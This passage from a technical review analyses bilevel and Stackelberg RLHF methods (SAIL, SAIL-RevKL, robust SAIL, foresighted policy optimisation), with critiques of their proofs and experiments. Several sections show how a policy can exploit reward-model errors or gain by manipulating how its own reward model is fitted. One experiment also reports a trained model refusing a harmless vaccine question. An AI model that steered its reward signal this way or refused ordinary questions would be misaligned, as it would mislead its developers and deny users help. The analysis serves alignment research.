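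Mixing in original labels limits the damage. For a fixed pair with a true gap of 2, using the model's own labels 30% of the time moves the best-fitting gap to 2.83, so the model predicts that 94% of people will choose the better response when the true figure is 88%. If the model's own labels are used 90% of the time, gradient descent from any starting gap below about −0.2 settles at a gap of about −3.6, where the model confidently prefers the worse response.

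In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) also label new responses with the reward implied by a DPO-trained model. They correct this reward for length and mix earlier data into later rounds. They report a gain of more than 8% on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, so self-labelling can help despite the risk.

### Three variants and their results

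Ding and colleagues test three versions of SAIL. Each version's name gives the sources of its prompts, responses and preference labels, in that order, with D for the dataset, P for the policy and R for a separate reward model. All three combine training on the new pairs or labels with ordinary DPO training on the original dataset.

| Variant | Responses | New labels | Added gradient terms |
|---|---|---|---|
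| DDP | Dataset | Policy | Self-labelling |
| DPP | Policy | Policy | Sampling and self-labelling |
| DPR | Policy | Reward model | Sampling |

DPR is the closest to the bilevel problem, with the reward model taking the place of people. DDP generates no responses, so it doesn't model data collection.

The first experiment trained Qwen1.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4 judged each trained model's responses against the preferred responses in the dataset. The table gives the best result for each variant after a search over the mixture weight and the coefficient of the added terms.

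| Variant | Win-rate gain over DPO | Gain in reward-model score | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | 3.9 points | 0.5 | 12% |
| DPP | 11.6 points | 3.6 | 86% |
| DPR | 11.4 points | 6.3 | 189% |

Choosing the best of many settings tends to exaggerate a gain. DPR also trained on labels from the same reward models that produced the scores in the third column, so its lead there is unsurprising. Its win rate is better evidence, because a different model did the judging.

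Ding and colleagues then used the chosen settings to train two larger models on UltraFeedback. They also scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, with GPT-4 Turbo grading the answers from 1 to 10.

| Method | Phi-3 3.8B, win rate | Phi-3 3.8B, MT-Bench | Llama-3 8B, win rate | Llama-3 8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 31.3% | 8.26 | 34.0% | 8.10 |
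| DPO | 34.2% | 8.44 | 39.1% | 8.05 |
| DDP | 40.9% | 8.15 | 36.4% | 8.08 |
| DPP | 46.7% | 8.55 | 50.4% | 8.33 |
| DPR | 42.3% | 8.37 | 47.2% | 8.61 |

DPP and DPR raised the win rate on both models by 8 to 13 points over DPO. The MT-Bench results were less consistent. DPR scored below DPO on Phi-3, and every method lowered Phi-3's score on the second turn. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so differences of a tenth or two of a point could easily be noise.

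DDP's results fit the analysis of self-labelling. On Llama-3, the average implied gap between the preferred and rejected responses rose from 3.32 with DPO to 4.30 with DDP, the largest of any method, but the win rate fell by 2.7 points. The model became more certain of its preferences without producing better answers. Ding and colleagues suggest that DDP overfits to responses like those in the dataset.

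### Fresh responses or the extra gradient?

In their abstract, Ding and colleagues claim a significant improvement over state-of-the-art iterative RLHF, but neither of the paper's result tables includes an iterative method. They say iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh pairs, takes too much computation to be a main baseline. Ordinary DPO never trains on new responses, so beating it doesn't show that the sampling term helps.

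DPR adds fresh responses, labels from a separate reward model and the sampling term to the DPO baseline. Setting the sampling term's coefficient to zero while keeping the other two changes would isolate its effect. DPP's gain is harder to explain by fresh data alone, because the DPO term averages to zero on pairs that the model labels itself. The gain must then come from the added terms or from training less on the original pairs.

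The sample code in the paper's appendix makes the sampling term's role even less clear. The formula multiplies each response's log-probability gradient by the loss, but the code also divides by the log-probability. Log-probabilities are negative, so this reverses the sign. For a pair with a loss of 0.7 and a response with a log-probability of −100, the multiplier should be 0.7, but the code gives −0.007. As a result, the code weakly pushes the policy towards badly predicted pairs, while SAIL's objective requires pushing it away from them. If the experiments used this code, their gains can't be evidence for the bilevel gradient.

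A master's paper by Vibhu Agrawal, one of Ding's co-authors, comes closer to an ablation. He trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in repeated rounds, each using pairs of responses from the previous round's model. Both DPO and SAIL used two generated responses per prompt, but only SAIL included the sampling term. The tasks were writing positive film reviews, avoiding toxic text and answering questions, with automatic scoring in place of human labels.

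Agrawal reports that SAIL consistently outperformed DPO on sentiment and question answering. This is better evidence for the sampling term than the comparison with offline DPO. But the results appear only as curves, without numbers or error bars. SAIL also had an extra coefficient to tune, which worked best at about 0.3 for sentiment and 0.1 for question answering. Finally, the pairs came from the previous round's policy, and the sampling term is correct only for pairs from the current policy.

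### Can gradient descent find the minimum?

A single loss can still have a shape that traps gradient descent. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, study this for log-linear policies:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(\theta^\top\psi(x,y)\big).$$

The feature vector $\psi(x,y)$ is fixed and has length at most 1. This describes a model whose earlier layers stay frozen while only its last layer trains. The implied reward gap is then linear in the parameters:

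$$g_\theta(y,y')=\beta\,(\theta-\theta_0)^\top\big(\psi(x,y)-\psi(x,y')\big),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and also gives the reference policy.

With fixed pairs, the DPO loss is convex in $\theta$, so any local minimum is a global one. The loss may no longer be convex when the pairs are sampled from $\pi_\theta$, because their probabilities also change with $\theta$. Wu and colleagues split the curvature into four parts. The part that comes from the log-probabilities of the sampled responses is negative, and its size is proportional to the loss on each pair. They argue that this part eventually dominates as the policy moves away from its starting point.

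Their first theorem states that the SAIL loss is strongly convex within a distance $B$ of $\theta_0$ if $\beta B<0.174$. (They call it strongly concave because they maximise the negative of the loss.) Even if the theorem were correct, it would cover only a small region, where implied gaps are at most $2\beta B$, or about 0.35, so the policy could not predict a preference stronger than about 59 to 41.

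The theorem is false as stated. Its proof reverses the sign of the part that makes the loss curve downwards, and an example with two responses contradicts the theorem. Suppose the starting policy gives the better response 10% of the time, people prefer that response 88% of the time, and $\beta=0.1$. At the starting policy, the loss curves downwards, with a second derivative of −0.0105. As the policy gives the better response more often, its predictions improve and more of its pairs contain both responses, so the improvement applies to more pairs. The loss therefore falls at an increasing rate.

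### Adding a second KL penalty

Wu and colleagues correct the shape of the loss by adding a penalty, in a method they call SAIL-RevKL:

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAIL}}(\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

They call this a reverse KL penalty because its arguments are in the opposite order to the KL term in the RLHF objective. It averages over the reference policy's responses, so it penalises the trained policy for making any of them much less likely. It has the same gradient as training the policy to imitate samples from the reference policy.

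For a log-linear policy, the penalty's second derivative is the covariance of the features under $\pi_\theta$, also called the Fisher information. Wu and colleagues assume that this matrix has a positive minimum eigenvalue throughout a bounded set around $\theta_0$. A large enough $\gamma$ then makes the whole loss strongly convex on that set, despite the error in the first theorem. In the counterexample, $\gamma$ must exceed about 0.12 to make the loss convex at the starting point. The paper's formula for the required $\gamma$ has the same sign error and would allow $\gamma=0$ there.

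Strong convexity means the loss has one minimum and no other stationary points inside the set. Wu and colleagues derive a sample count of order $\epsilon^{-1}\log(1/\epsilon)$ for coming within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss. This is a stronger guarantee than the stationary-point results for general bilevel methods, but the proof's error bound shrinks only if the largest curvature is less than about 1.62 times the smallest, which is unlikely with thousands of features. Standard results for strongly convex losses don't need this restriction, so a better proof could probably remove it.

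The proof also assumes that the algorithm's gradient estimates are correct on average. Read literally, the printed algorithm samples a batch of pairs and differentiates their loss with the pairs held fixed. The resulting gradient includes the DPO term but omits the sampling term, so the estimates would be biased and the guarantee would not apply.

The penalty makes optimisation easier, but it also moves the minimum, by a distance that Wu and colleagues bound in proportion to $\gamma$. In the two-response example, where the reference policy gives each response half the time, $\gamma=0.1$ lowers the best gap from 1.08 to 0.93. The policy then gives the better response 72% of the time, further from the 88% that is optimal under the RLHF objective.

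### What SAIL-RevKL achieved

Wu and colleagues tested SAIL-RevKL on four simulated robot tasks and reported effect sizes, which are differences in mean reward divided by the variation between runs.

| Compared with | Open a door | Walker, walk | Walker, stand | Cheetah, run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Plain SAIL | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

All the differences favour SAIL-RevKL, and most are small to medium by the usual conventions. With ten runs per method, even the largest would fall just short of statistical significance. On the door and walking tasks, SAIL-RevKL's advantage over plain SAIL was larger than its advantage over PEBBLE. Plain SAIL may therefore have done worse than PEBBLE on those tasks, although the two comparisons use different measures of variation.

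For language models, Wu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a frozen network. GPT-4 again compared the trained model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones.

| Model and dataset | DPO | SAIL | SAIL-RevKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 26% | 29% | 43% |
| Qwen 0.5B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, UltraFeedback | 11% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3 8B, UltraFeedback | 22% | 23% | 34% |

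Plain SAIL beat DPO by 1 to 4 points here, much less than DPP and DPR gained in the original experiments. All the rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test prompts. With 100 prompts, a rate near 25% has a standard error of about 4 points, so these results are consistent with no gain from SAIL.

SAIL-RevKL's gains over SAIL are larger, but win rates alone overstate the gain on Phi-3. SAIL tied 60% of its comparisons there and lost 25%, while SAIL-RevKL tied 40% and lost 30%. SAIL-RevKL won more often, but its average score relative to the dataset's responses was slightly lower.

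LoRA changes a model's features, so the theorem doesn't cover these runs. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the UltraFeedback experiment with only the last layer trainable, and tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The best weight raised the win rate from 1% to 4% for Qwen, from 16% to 23% for Phi-3 and from 5% to 13% for Llama-3.

These comparisons test the reverse KL penalty but don't show whether the sampling term helps. The penalty could help ordinary DPO just as much, since keeping the reference policy's good responses likely doesn't depend on where the pairs came from. Adding the penalty to the DPO baseline would show whether it does.

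### Allowing for wrong labels

SAIL also assumes that the labels reflect the preferences the developer wants. If labellers favour wordy answers, the policy learns to produce them, and later comparisons contain more of them. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) models such errors by letting the probability of each label differ from its observed value by up to $\rho$, and minimises the SAIL loss under the worst errors within that limit.

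The worst case has a simple formula. For a given pair, the expected loss is linear in the label probability, so the worst error is always the full $\rho$ in one direction. Changing the label from one response to the other changes the loss by exactly the implied gap $|g_\theta|$, because $\log\sigma(t)-\log\sigma(-t)=t$. The robust loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_\rho(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAIL}}(\theta)+\rho\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,|g_\theta(y_1,y_2)|\,\big].$$

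For a pair whose implied and true gaps are both 2, the ordinary loss is 0.365. With $\rho=0.075$, the worst-case loss is $0.365+0.075\times2=0.515$. The added penalty discourages large implied gaps, which keeps the policy closer to the reference. If people's choices on a pair are within $\rho$ of an even split, learning any gap increases the pair's worst-case loss.

The average is taken over pairs sampled from the policy, so the policy can also lower the penalty by giving the same response almost every time. With two responses, a uniform reference and $\beta=1$, the average absolute gap is 0.42 when the policy's log-odds are 2 and 0.07 when they are 5. The robust loss therefore adds another incentive to change the data.

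This dependence on the policy also means the penalty isn't convex. For log-linear policies with finitely many responses, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal prove that a gradient method gets close to a nearly stationary point using on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples. Their gradient estimates include the sampling term. With $\rho=0$, the result also covers the original SAIL loss, but it doesn't guarantee a global minimum.

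The method was tested on a toy problem with 12 candidate responses per prompt and a policy with seven parameters. The training labels had a bias of up to $\rho$ towards a style unrelated to the true reward. The table gives averages over ten runs with $\rho=0.075$.

| | Plain SAIL | Robust SAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with correct labels | 0.6923 | 0.6931 |
| Loss with the worst labels | 0.6960 | 0.6932 |
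| Average gap in log-ratios | 0.4928 | 0.0025 |

The robust policy had a lower worst-case loss in all ten runs, but 0.6931 is the loss from predicting one half for every pair. The tiny gap in log-ratios confirms that the policy hardly moved from the reference, so it avoided the labellers' bias because it learned almost nothing.

Plain SAIL also learned little. The experiment used $\beta=0.1$, so a policy must change the log-odds between two responses by 20 to represent a reward gap of 2. Such a policy would almost never produce both responses, and its loss would again be close to 0.693. The experiment confirms that the penalty reduces sensitivity to wrong labels, but it measures only prediction loss, not whether either policy gives better responses.

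## What changes if the policy is the leader and the reward model the follower?

When the policy leads, its gradient gains a term for how its outputs will change the next reward model. If the reward model can represent people's preferences, this term vanishes and the leader's best policy is the one the developer wants. If it can't, the term sometimes corrects the reward model's errors and sometimes favours outputs that inflate its scores. Researchers have reported better policies with this ordering, but the largest gains came from a method that uses the true preferences during policy training.

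### The reversed problem

The policy parameters $\theta$ are now at the upper level and the reward parameters $\phi$ at the lower level:

$$\max_\theta\;F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))\quad\text{subject to}\quad\phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi\;L(\theta,\phi).$$

$J$ is the usual RLHF objective, the average learned reward minus the KL penalty. $L$ is the reward model's loss on outputs of the policy $\pi_\theta$. PARL's leader minimises prediction loss, while the leader here maximises learned reward, so the two formulations differ in their goals as well as in the order of moves.

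Makar-Limanov and colleagues proposed this ordering in 2024 under the name STA-RLHF. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes their method as searching for a Stackelberg equilibrium by nested optimisation, updating the reward model in an inner loop for each policy update. Several of the same researchers applied the idea to ordinary reinforcement learning, where an actor (the policy) trains alongside a critic that estimates its future return. In that work, Prakash, He and colleagues make the actor the leader and include the critic's reaction in the actor's gradient. They warn that the inverse-Hessian calculation this requires can be numerically unstable.

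In the two-response example, the reversed problem has no bias. The reward model fits a gap of 2 for any policy that gives both responses, so the policy can't change the gap by changing the data. The optimal policy gives the better response 88% of the time, the same as a policy trained on the true reward. PARL's optimum gives it only 75% of the time.

### The steering term

Gauthier and colleagues work out what the leader in effect maximises when the reward model does react. They start with a simpler kind of feedback, in which people rate each response with its true reward, a number $U(x,y)$. The loss on one response is $\ell=\tfrac12(r_\phi-U)^2$.

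By the chain rule, the policy's total gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta F=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{usual policy gradient}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

Implicit differentiation gives the reward model's reaction, as it gave the policy's reaction in A-PARL:

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the reward model's loss. The policy affects that loss only through the probabilities of its responses, so the mixed derivative is an average over responses:

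$$\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\phi\ell(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\big].$$

Combining the two formulas gives

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[I(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\big],\qquad I(x,y)=-H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\ell(x,y).$$

Statisticians call $I(x,y)$ an influence function. It measures how the fitted parameters would change if one response had slightly more weight in the training data.

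Let $\bar g=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi]$ be the direction in parameter space that raises the policy's average learned reward fastest. This is also $\nabla_\phi J$, because the KL penalty doesn't depend on $\phi$. The steering term is then an ordinary policy gradient with $\langle\bar g,I(x,y)\rangle$ as the reward, so at each point the leader's gradient is the one it would have under the effective reward

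$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)+\langle\bar g,I(x,y)\rangle.$$

A response gets a bonus if training the reward model on it would raise the average score of the policy's responses. For comparisons, Gauthier and colleagues derive the same formula, but replace the influence of a single response with the influence of a pair, one from the policy and one from the reference policy.

### Alignment collapse

Iterative RLHF leaves out the steering term. Gauthier and colleagues argue that without it, the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces those errors. They call this "alignment collapse".

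A one-dimensional version of their linear example shows how it can happen. A response is a number $y$, and its true reward is $10\,e^{-0.3(y-2)^2}$, which peaks at $y=2$. The reward model can only predict $w\,y$. A penalty of $0.1\,y^2$ replaces the KL penalty.

For a given $w$, the best response is $y=5w$. The developer rates that response, corrects $w$ slightly and retrains the policy. If $w$ starts small and positive, repeating these steps leads to $y\approx3.96$, where the true reward is only 3.1. If the developer instead optimizes the policy knowing that refitting will make the predicted reward match the true one at whatever $y$ the policy produces, the result is $y\approx1.94$, where the true reward is 9.99.

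But the repeated process ends at $y\approx3.96$, where the reward model correctly predicts a reward of 3.1. The model gets the slope wrong, however. It predicts that a larger $y$ would earn more, while the true reward is falling steeply, and ratings of a single response can't reveal this. In the version with many dimensions, Gauthier and colleagues prove that the policy moves only along the line set by the reward model's initial weights and overshoots the best point on that line.

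In their appendix's account of the failure, retraining does correct the overrated outputs, but by then the policy has moved on to others that the reward model overrates. The length example behaved this way when the policy concentrated on its top choice, which alternated between C and A. This account also fits the experiments better than the claim that retraining reinforces errors, since keeping old data prevented the failure.

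### When the term corrects errors

With numerical ratings, there is a common case in which the steering term corrects the reward model completely. Suppose the reward model has a free constant that it adds to every score, as most networks do in their last layer, and no regulariser. Fitting that constant by least squares makes the average error zero on the policy's own outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r_{\phi^*(\theta)}]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[U].$$

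The leader's objective is therefore the average true reward minus the KL penalty, even if the reward model is badly misspecified. The steering term is $-(r_\phi-U)$, so the effective reward is exactly $U$. This result isn't in the paper, but it supports Gauthier and colleagues' claim that a foresighted policy discounts overrated responses and favours underrated ones.

The effect of making the policy the leader depends on refitting the reward model fully to the current policy's outputs. It also depends on a free constant, without which the policy can do better by making the reward model worse.

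### When it rewards manipulation

Suppose a reward model has one parameter, $w$, and scores response A as $w$ and response B as $-w$. People rate A at 1 and B at −5, and there is no KL penalty, so the policy should always give A.

| | Always A | B one time in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted $w$ | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average learned reward | 1 | 1.125 |
| Average true reward | 1 | 0.25 |

The policy in the right-hand column is the leader's optimum. It gives a terrible response because low ratings for B increase $w$, which raises the score of A. Repeated refitting avoids this because, with any positive $w$, the policy always gives A, the refit gives $w=1$, and nothing changes after that.

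The effective reward shows the leader's incentive. When the policy always gives A, the reward model overrates B, scoring it −1 instead of −5. The steering term still adds a bonus of 4, so B's effective reward is 3, compared with 1 for A. Correcting the error about B would create a new error in favour of A, from which the leader would gain.

Gauthier and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they write that samples which push the reward model to overestimate their own reward receive a "positive implicit bonus". Elsewhere they describe the term as self-correcting. Both can be true, depending on the reward model. The bonus equals

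$$-(r_\phi(y)-U(y))\;\bar g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y),$$

so it penalises an overrated response only if lowering that response's score would also lower the policy's average score. If the two scores move in opposite directions, as they do for A and B, the response gets a bonus for being overrated.

Unlike PARL's policy, a policy that is the leader can gain by influencing how it learns its own reward, a problem Armstrong and colleagues warned about.

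### Steering with comparisons

With comparisons, a free constant no longer protects against manipulation, because it cancels when the reward model subtracts one score from another. For instance, in the length example, the reward model scores a response as $w$ times its length, $\beta=1$, and the reference policy produces each response with equal probability. If each comparison pairs a response from the policy with one from the reference policy, repeated refitting settles at $w\approx0.35$. The steering term at that point is:

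| Response | Length | True reward | Learned reward | Steering bonus | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.56 | 0.56 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.32 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.26 | 0.44 |

A is the worst response, but it has the highest effective reward. It is short and people dislike it, so comparisons that include it lead the reward model to give higher scores to longer responses, including B and C. A small step along the leader's gradient makes A more common and lowers the average true reward.

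The result also depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which comparisons can't determine. Suppose the reward model used $w$ times (length − 2), so C always scored zero. Every predicted choice would be the same, but the bonus would change sign, to −0.35 for A and +0.16 for C. Adding a constant to all rewards makes no difference in ordinary RLHF, but here the amount added is $-2w$, and the leader can change $w$.

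Gauthier and colleagues assume a strongly convex loss, which a regulariser can provide, so their reward model has a definite zero point. But that zero point comes from the regulariser and the model's design, not from people's preferences. Scoring the policy relative to the reference policy's average reward would remove the ambiguity. In the example, this reduces A's bonus to 0.10 but doesn't eliminate it.

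If the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, the steering term disappears, apart from any effect of the regulariser. Every predicted probability is then correct at the best fit, so each pair's average influence is zero.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) to restore the missing term. FPO adds a correction with weight $\gamma$ to the learned reward. The correction has three forms, shown here for numerical ratings.

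| Form | Correction | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\langle\bar g,I(x,y)\rangle$ | Inverse Hessian and true reward |
| Relaxed | $-(r_\phi-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi\rVert^2$ | True reward |
| Lookahead | $r_{\phi_t}-r_{\phi_{t-1}}$ | The last two versions of the reward model |

The relaxed form replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and uses the current reward parameters instead of the best-fit ones. It also replaces $\bar g$, the average gradient over the policy's outputs, with the gradient for the response itself. The result measures how much one training step on a response would change that response's score.

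Gauthier and colleagues present this as an approximation, but the last replacement changes the incentive. The squared norm is never negative, so with numerical ratings the relaxed form never rewards a response for being overrated. In the example with ratings of 1 and −5, the exact correction for B is +4 and the relaxed correction is −4. The relaxed form is safer here because it leaves out how training on B would affect A's score.

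The relaxed form also passes the true reward directly to the policy. When $\gamma\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi\rVert^2=1$, the corrected reward equals $U$. A developer who could calculate $U$ for every response would have little need for a reward model.

The lookahead form avoids this problem by extrapolating. If the latest update lowered a response's score from 3.0 to 2.8, the response was probably overrated, and the next update may lower it further. With $\gamma=5$, the corrected score is $2.8-5\times0.2=1.8$. The method assumes that the next update will move scores in the same direction, which is less reliable if the policy's outputs change quickly.

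For comparisons, the relaxed correction becomes

$$-\delta\,\big\langle\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y),\;\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)-\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y')\big\rangle,$$

where $\delta$ is the predicted minus the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. The lookahead version estimates $\delta$ from the latest change in the gap between the two scores. The inner product can be negative if the gradient for $y'$ is larger and points in a similar direction, so with comparisons even the relaxed form can reward an overrated response.

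### The simulation

Gauthier and colleagues tested the relaxed form on a problem in which each action is a list of ten numbers. The true reward was a single peak of height 10, and the reward model was a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 gradient steps, the developer's program rated five new actions, and the reward model trained on the latest 50.

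Standard iterative RLHF first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. FPO converged close to the peak, and the pattern held across five random seeds. But the FPO policy had an advantage because its correction used the true reward of every action it considered. The baseline policy could learn about the true reward only through the reward model. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of foresight from that of the extra information.

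Two further experiments show that standard iterative RLHF can avoid most of the failure without a steering term:

- With 256 units in each hidden layer instead of 32, the failure largely disappeared.
- With the small network, raising the number of stored actions from 1 to 500 didn't help consistently, but keeping all of them brought the policy close to the peak.

By the end of a run, the full history holds 20,000 rated actions from all stages of training. The reward model therefore keeps training on regions the policy has left, so it doesn't forget old mistakes and let the policy return to them.

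The researchers also checked whether the reward model's loss was strongly convex, as their theory assumes. It was not at any of the 81 points they examined. The policy gradients from the inverse-Hessian correction and the first-order one had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. This suggests that replacing the Hessian did little harm in this problem. But without strong convexity, the inverse-Hessian formula may not describe how the reward model would react, so the agreement doesn't validate either version.

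### The test on a language model

The language-model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight short responses to one prompt. Standard RLHF picked the response with the highest learned reward, and FPO the one with the highest corrected reward. The policy then trained to imitate the chosen response, and the reward model trained on a comparison between that response and one from a frozen copy of Llama. Only the reward model's last layer could change, which limited its capacity, and the simulation suggests that collapse is most likely when capacity is limited.

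Qwen3.5-9B, another language model, judged the trained models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

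The relaxed form's gain is too large to be chance variation between questions, but that form used the true preferences when choosing among the eight responses. Lookahead FPO is the fairer test because, like standard RLHF, it used the true preferences only to train the reward model. Its advantage has a p-value of 0.029 in a one-sided test, or about 0.057 in a two-sided one. Its win rate is 52.5% if ties count as half a win.

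These p-values also don't account for variation between training runs, because Gauthier and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed. The whole experiment took about ten hours on a laptop, so it would be easy to repeat.

The lookahead estimate gave the correct sign for the reward model's error on 93% of candidate responses, and it changed which response the policy trained on in 224 of the 500 rounds. It is uncertain whether those changes produced a better model.

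The "true preferences" in this experiment came from the frozen copy of Llama. A response's true reward was 5 plus its average log-probability per token under that model, within set limits, so text that the original model was likely to produce scored well. Since the policy started from the same model, the relaxed correction probably pulled it back towards its starting point, much as a KL penalty would. The selection rule had no explicit KL penalty, and the results don't include the untrained model. Relaxed FPO may therefore have done better mainly because it changed the model less.

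The judge's instructions to penalize confident false statements may also have helped the relaxed model, which declined to answer in several of the published examples. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, it replied that it couldn't provide information, while the other two models correctly answered that none do.

### Which ordering fits a real training schedule?

| | Reward model leads (PARL) | Policy leads |
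|---|---|---|
| What the leader anticipates | How a new reward changes the policy and its outputs | How new outputs change the reward model |
| Leader's objective | Low prediction loss | High learned reward, minus the KL penalty |
| Result with a well-specified reward model and unlimited data | Usually biased | Policy that is optimal for the true reward |
| Risk with a misspecified reward model | Favours pairs that are easy to predict | Favours outputs that inflate the scores |
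| Inverse Hessian in the exact gradient | Of the policy's return | Of the reward model's loss |

Making the policy the leader works better in the well-specified case because the reward model's loss stays at the lower level, where the data are fixed, so the reward model can't lower its loss by changing which pairs people compare. The drawback is that the reward model scores the policy.

Each ordering assumes that the follower finishes adapting before the leader moves again. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy is the natural leader when developers train the reward model close to convergence between policy updates. That ordering would suit a system that refits the reward model after every small change to the policy. But each refit needs new labels, and developers of large language models collect labels in big batches, with many policy updates between batches. PARL's ordering needs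 a fully retrained policy after every small change to the reward model, which takes far more computation.

In the roughly weekly cycles at Anthropic and Meta, developers trained the policy extensively on one reward model and then fitted the next reward model to new data. Neither model was updated in small steps while the other adapted fully, so neither formulation describes the schedule exactly. The final round is closer to PARL's ordering because the developer fixes a reward model, trains the policy on it and releases the result, and there is no later reward model for that policy to influence.

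Reusing old comparisons further weakens the case for a steering term. If the current policy supplies only a tenth of the training data, a change in its outputs moves the reward model roughly a tenth as far as it would with fresh data alone. The full-history result in the simulation is consistent with this.

### Games with a different follower

Other alignment methods also use the name Stackelberg and put the policy first, but their followers are not reward models refitted to new data.

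In Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, the follower is a second policy. The leader writes a response $y$, and the follower reads it and tries to write a response $y'$ that people would prefer. Without KL penalties, the problem for each prompt is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\min_{y'}\,P(y\succ y')\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the leader's policy, the minimum is over the follower's possible replies, and the probability $P$ comes from a preference model or a language model acting as judge.

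This formulation gives a definite answer even when preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The follower can beat A with 60% support, B with 65%, and C with 75%, so the leader chooses A, the response that loses by the least. The follower answers A with C. If it then answers its own response, it gives B, so the three responses include each group's favourite.

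Pásztor and colleagues report that the follower's responses beat those of RLHF and Nash methods, though the follower benefits from seeing a first attempt. The preference function stays fixed as the policies change, so the formulation doesn't model data collection.

*Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the follower an adversary that alters the preference data. The policy maximises DPO's log-likelihood under the worst distribution within a distance $\epsilon$ of the observed one. This protects against wrong labels and shifts in the data, whatever their cause. The formulation doesn't model how the policy's own outputs would change the comparisons.

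Their algorithm starts from 2,000 human-labelled comparisons, a thirtieth of the labels in UltraFeedback, and has the policy label further pairs. After three rounds, Llama-3 8B reached a 40% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The theory gives little reason to think the game formulation produced this result. The algorithm measures distance as the average amount by which the follower moves the policy's implied reward gaps. The slope of the DPO loss never exceeds 1 in size, so moving the gaps by $\epsilon$ on average adds at most $\epsilon$ to the loss. If the gaps are unbounded, the follower can get arbitrarily close to that limit by moving a tiny share of them very far. The worst case therefore adds the same $\epsilon$ for every policy, so the leader's best choice is the ordinary DPO solution.

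Chu and colleagues also claim a theoretical advantage over DPO when the true preferences lie more than $2\epsilon$ from the data. But their guarantee covers only distances up to $\epsilon$, so it doesn't apply in that case.

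## Do simpler ways of handling the data give the same benefit?

Several simpler methods have improved language models without a hypergradient. Developers can collect new comparisons in rounds, reweight old ones, choose more informative pairs, or label only the prompts on which reward models disagree. But no published experiment appears to compare these methods with a bilevel one using the same number of labels and the same compute, so it isn't clear whether a hypergradient would add anything to them.

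### What a bilevel method adds to the pipeline

In iterative RLHF, the developer makes many reward updates on each batch of labels. The exact hypergradient doesn't allow this reuse because it requires pairs sampled from the policy trained on the current reward model, and every reward update changes that policy.

| Method | Labels the method assumes | Training between updates | Extra networks or derivatives |
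|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative RLHF | One batch per round, used for many reward updates | A long policy run in each round | None |
| A-PARL | Fresh pairs for every reward update | Policy close to its optimum | Policy's Hessian, or an approximation |
| PBRL | Fresh pairs for every joint update | Second policy close to its optimum | A second policy |
| AHO | Fresh pairs for every reward update | Policy close to its optimum | Two networks that predict accumulated reward gradients |
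| SAIL | Fresh pairs for every policy update | None, since there is only one network | Log-probability gradients, which DPO already uses |
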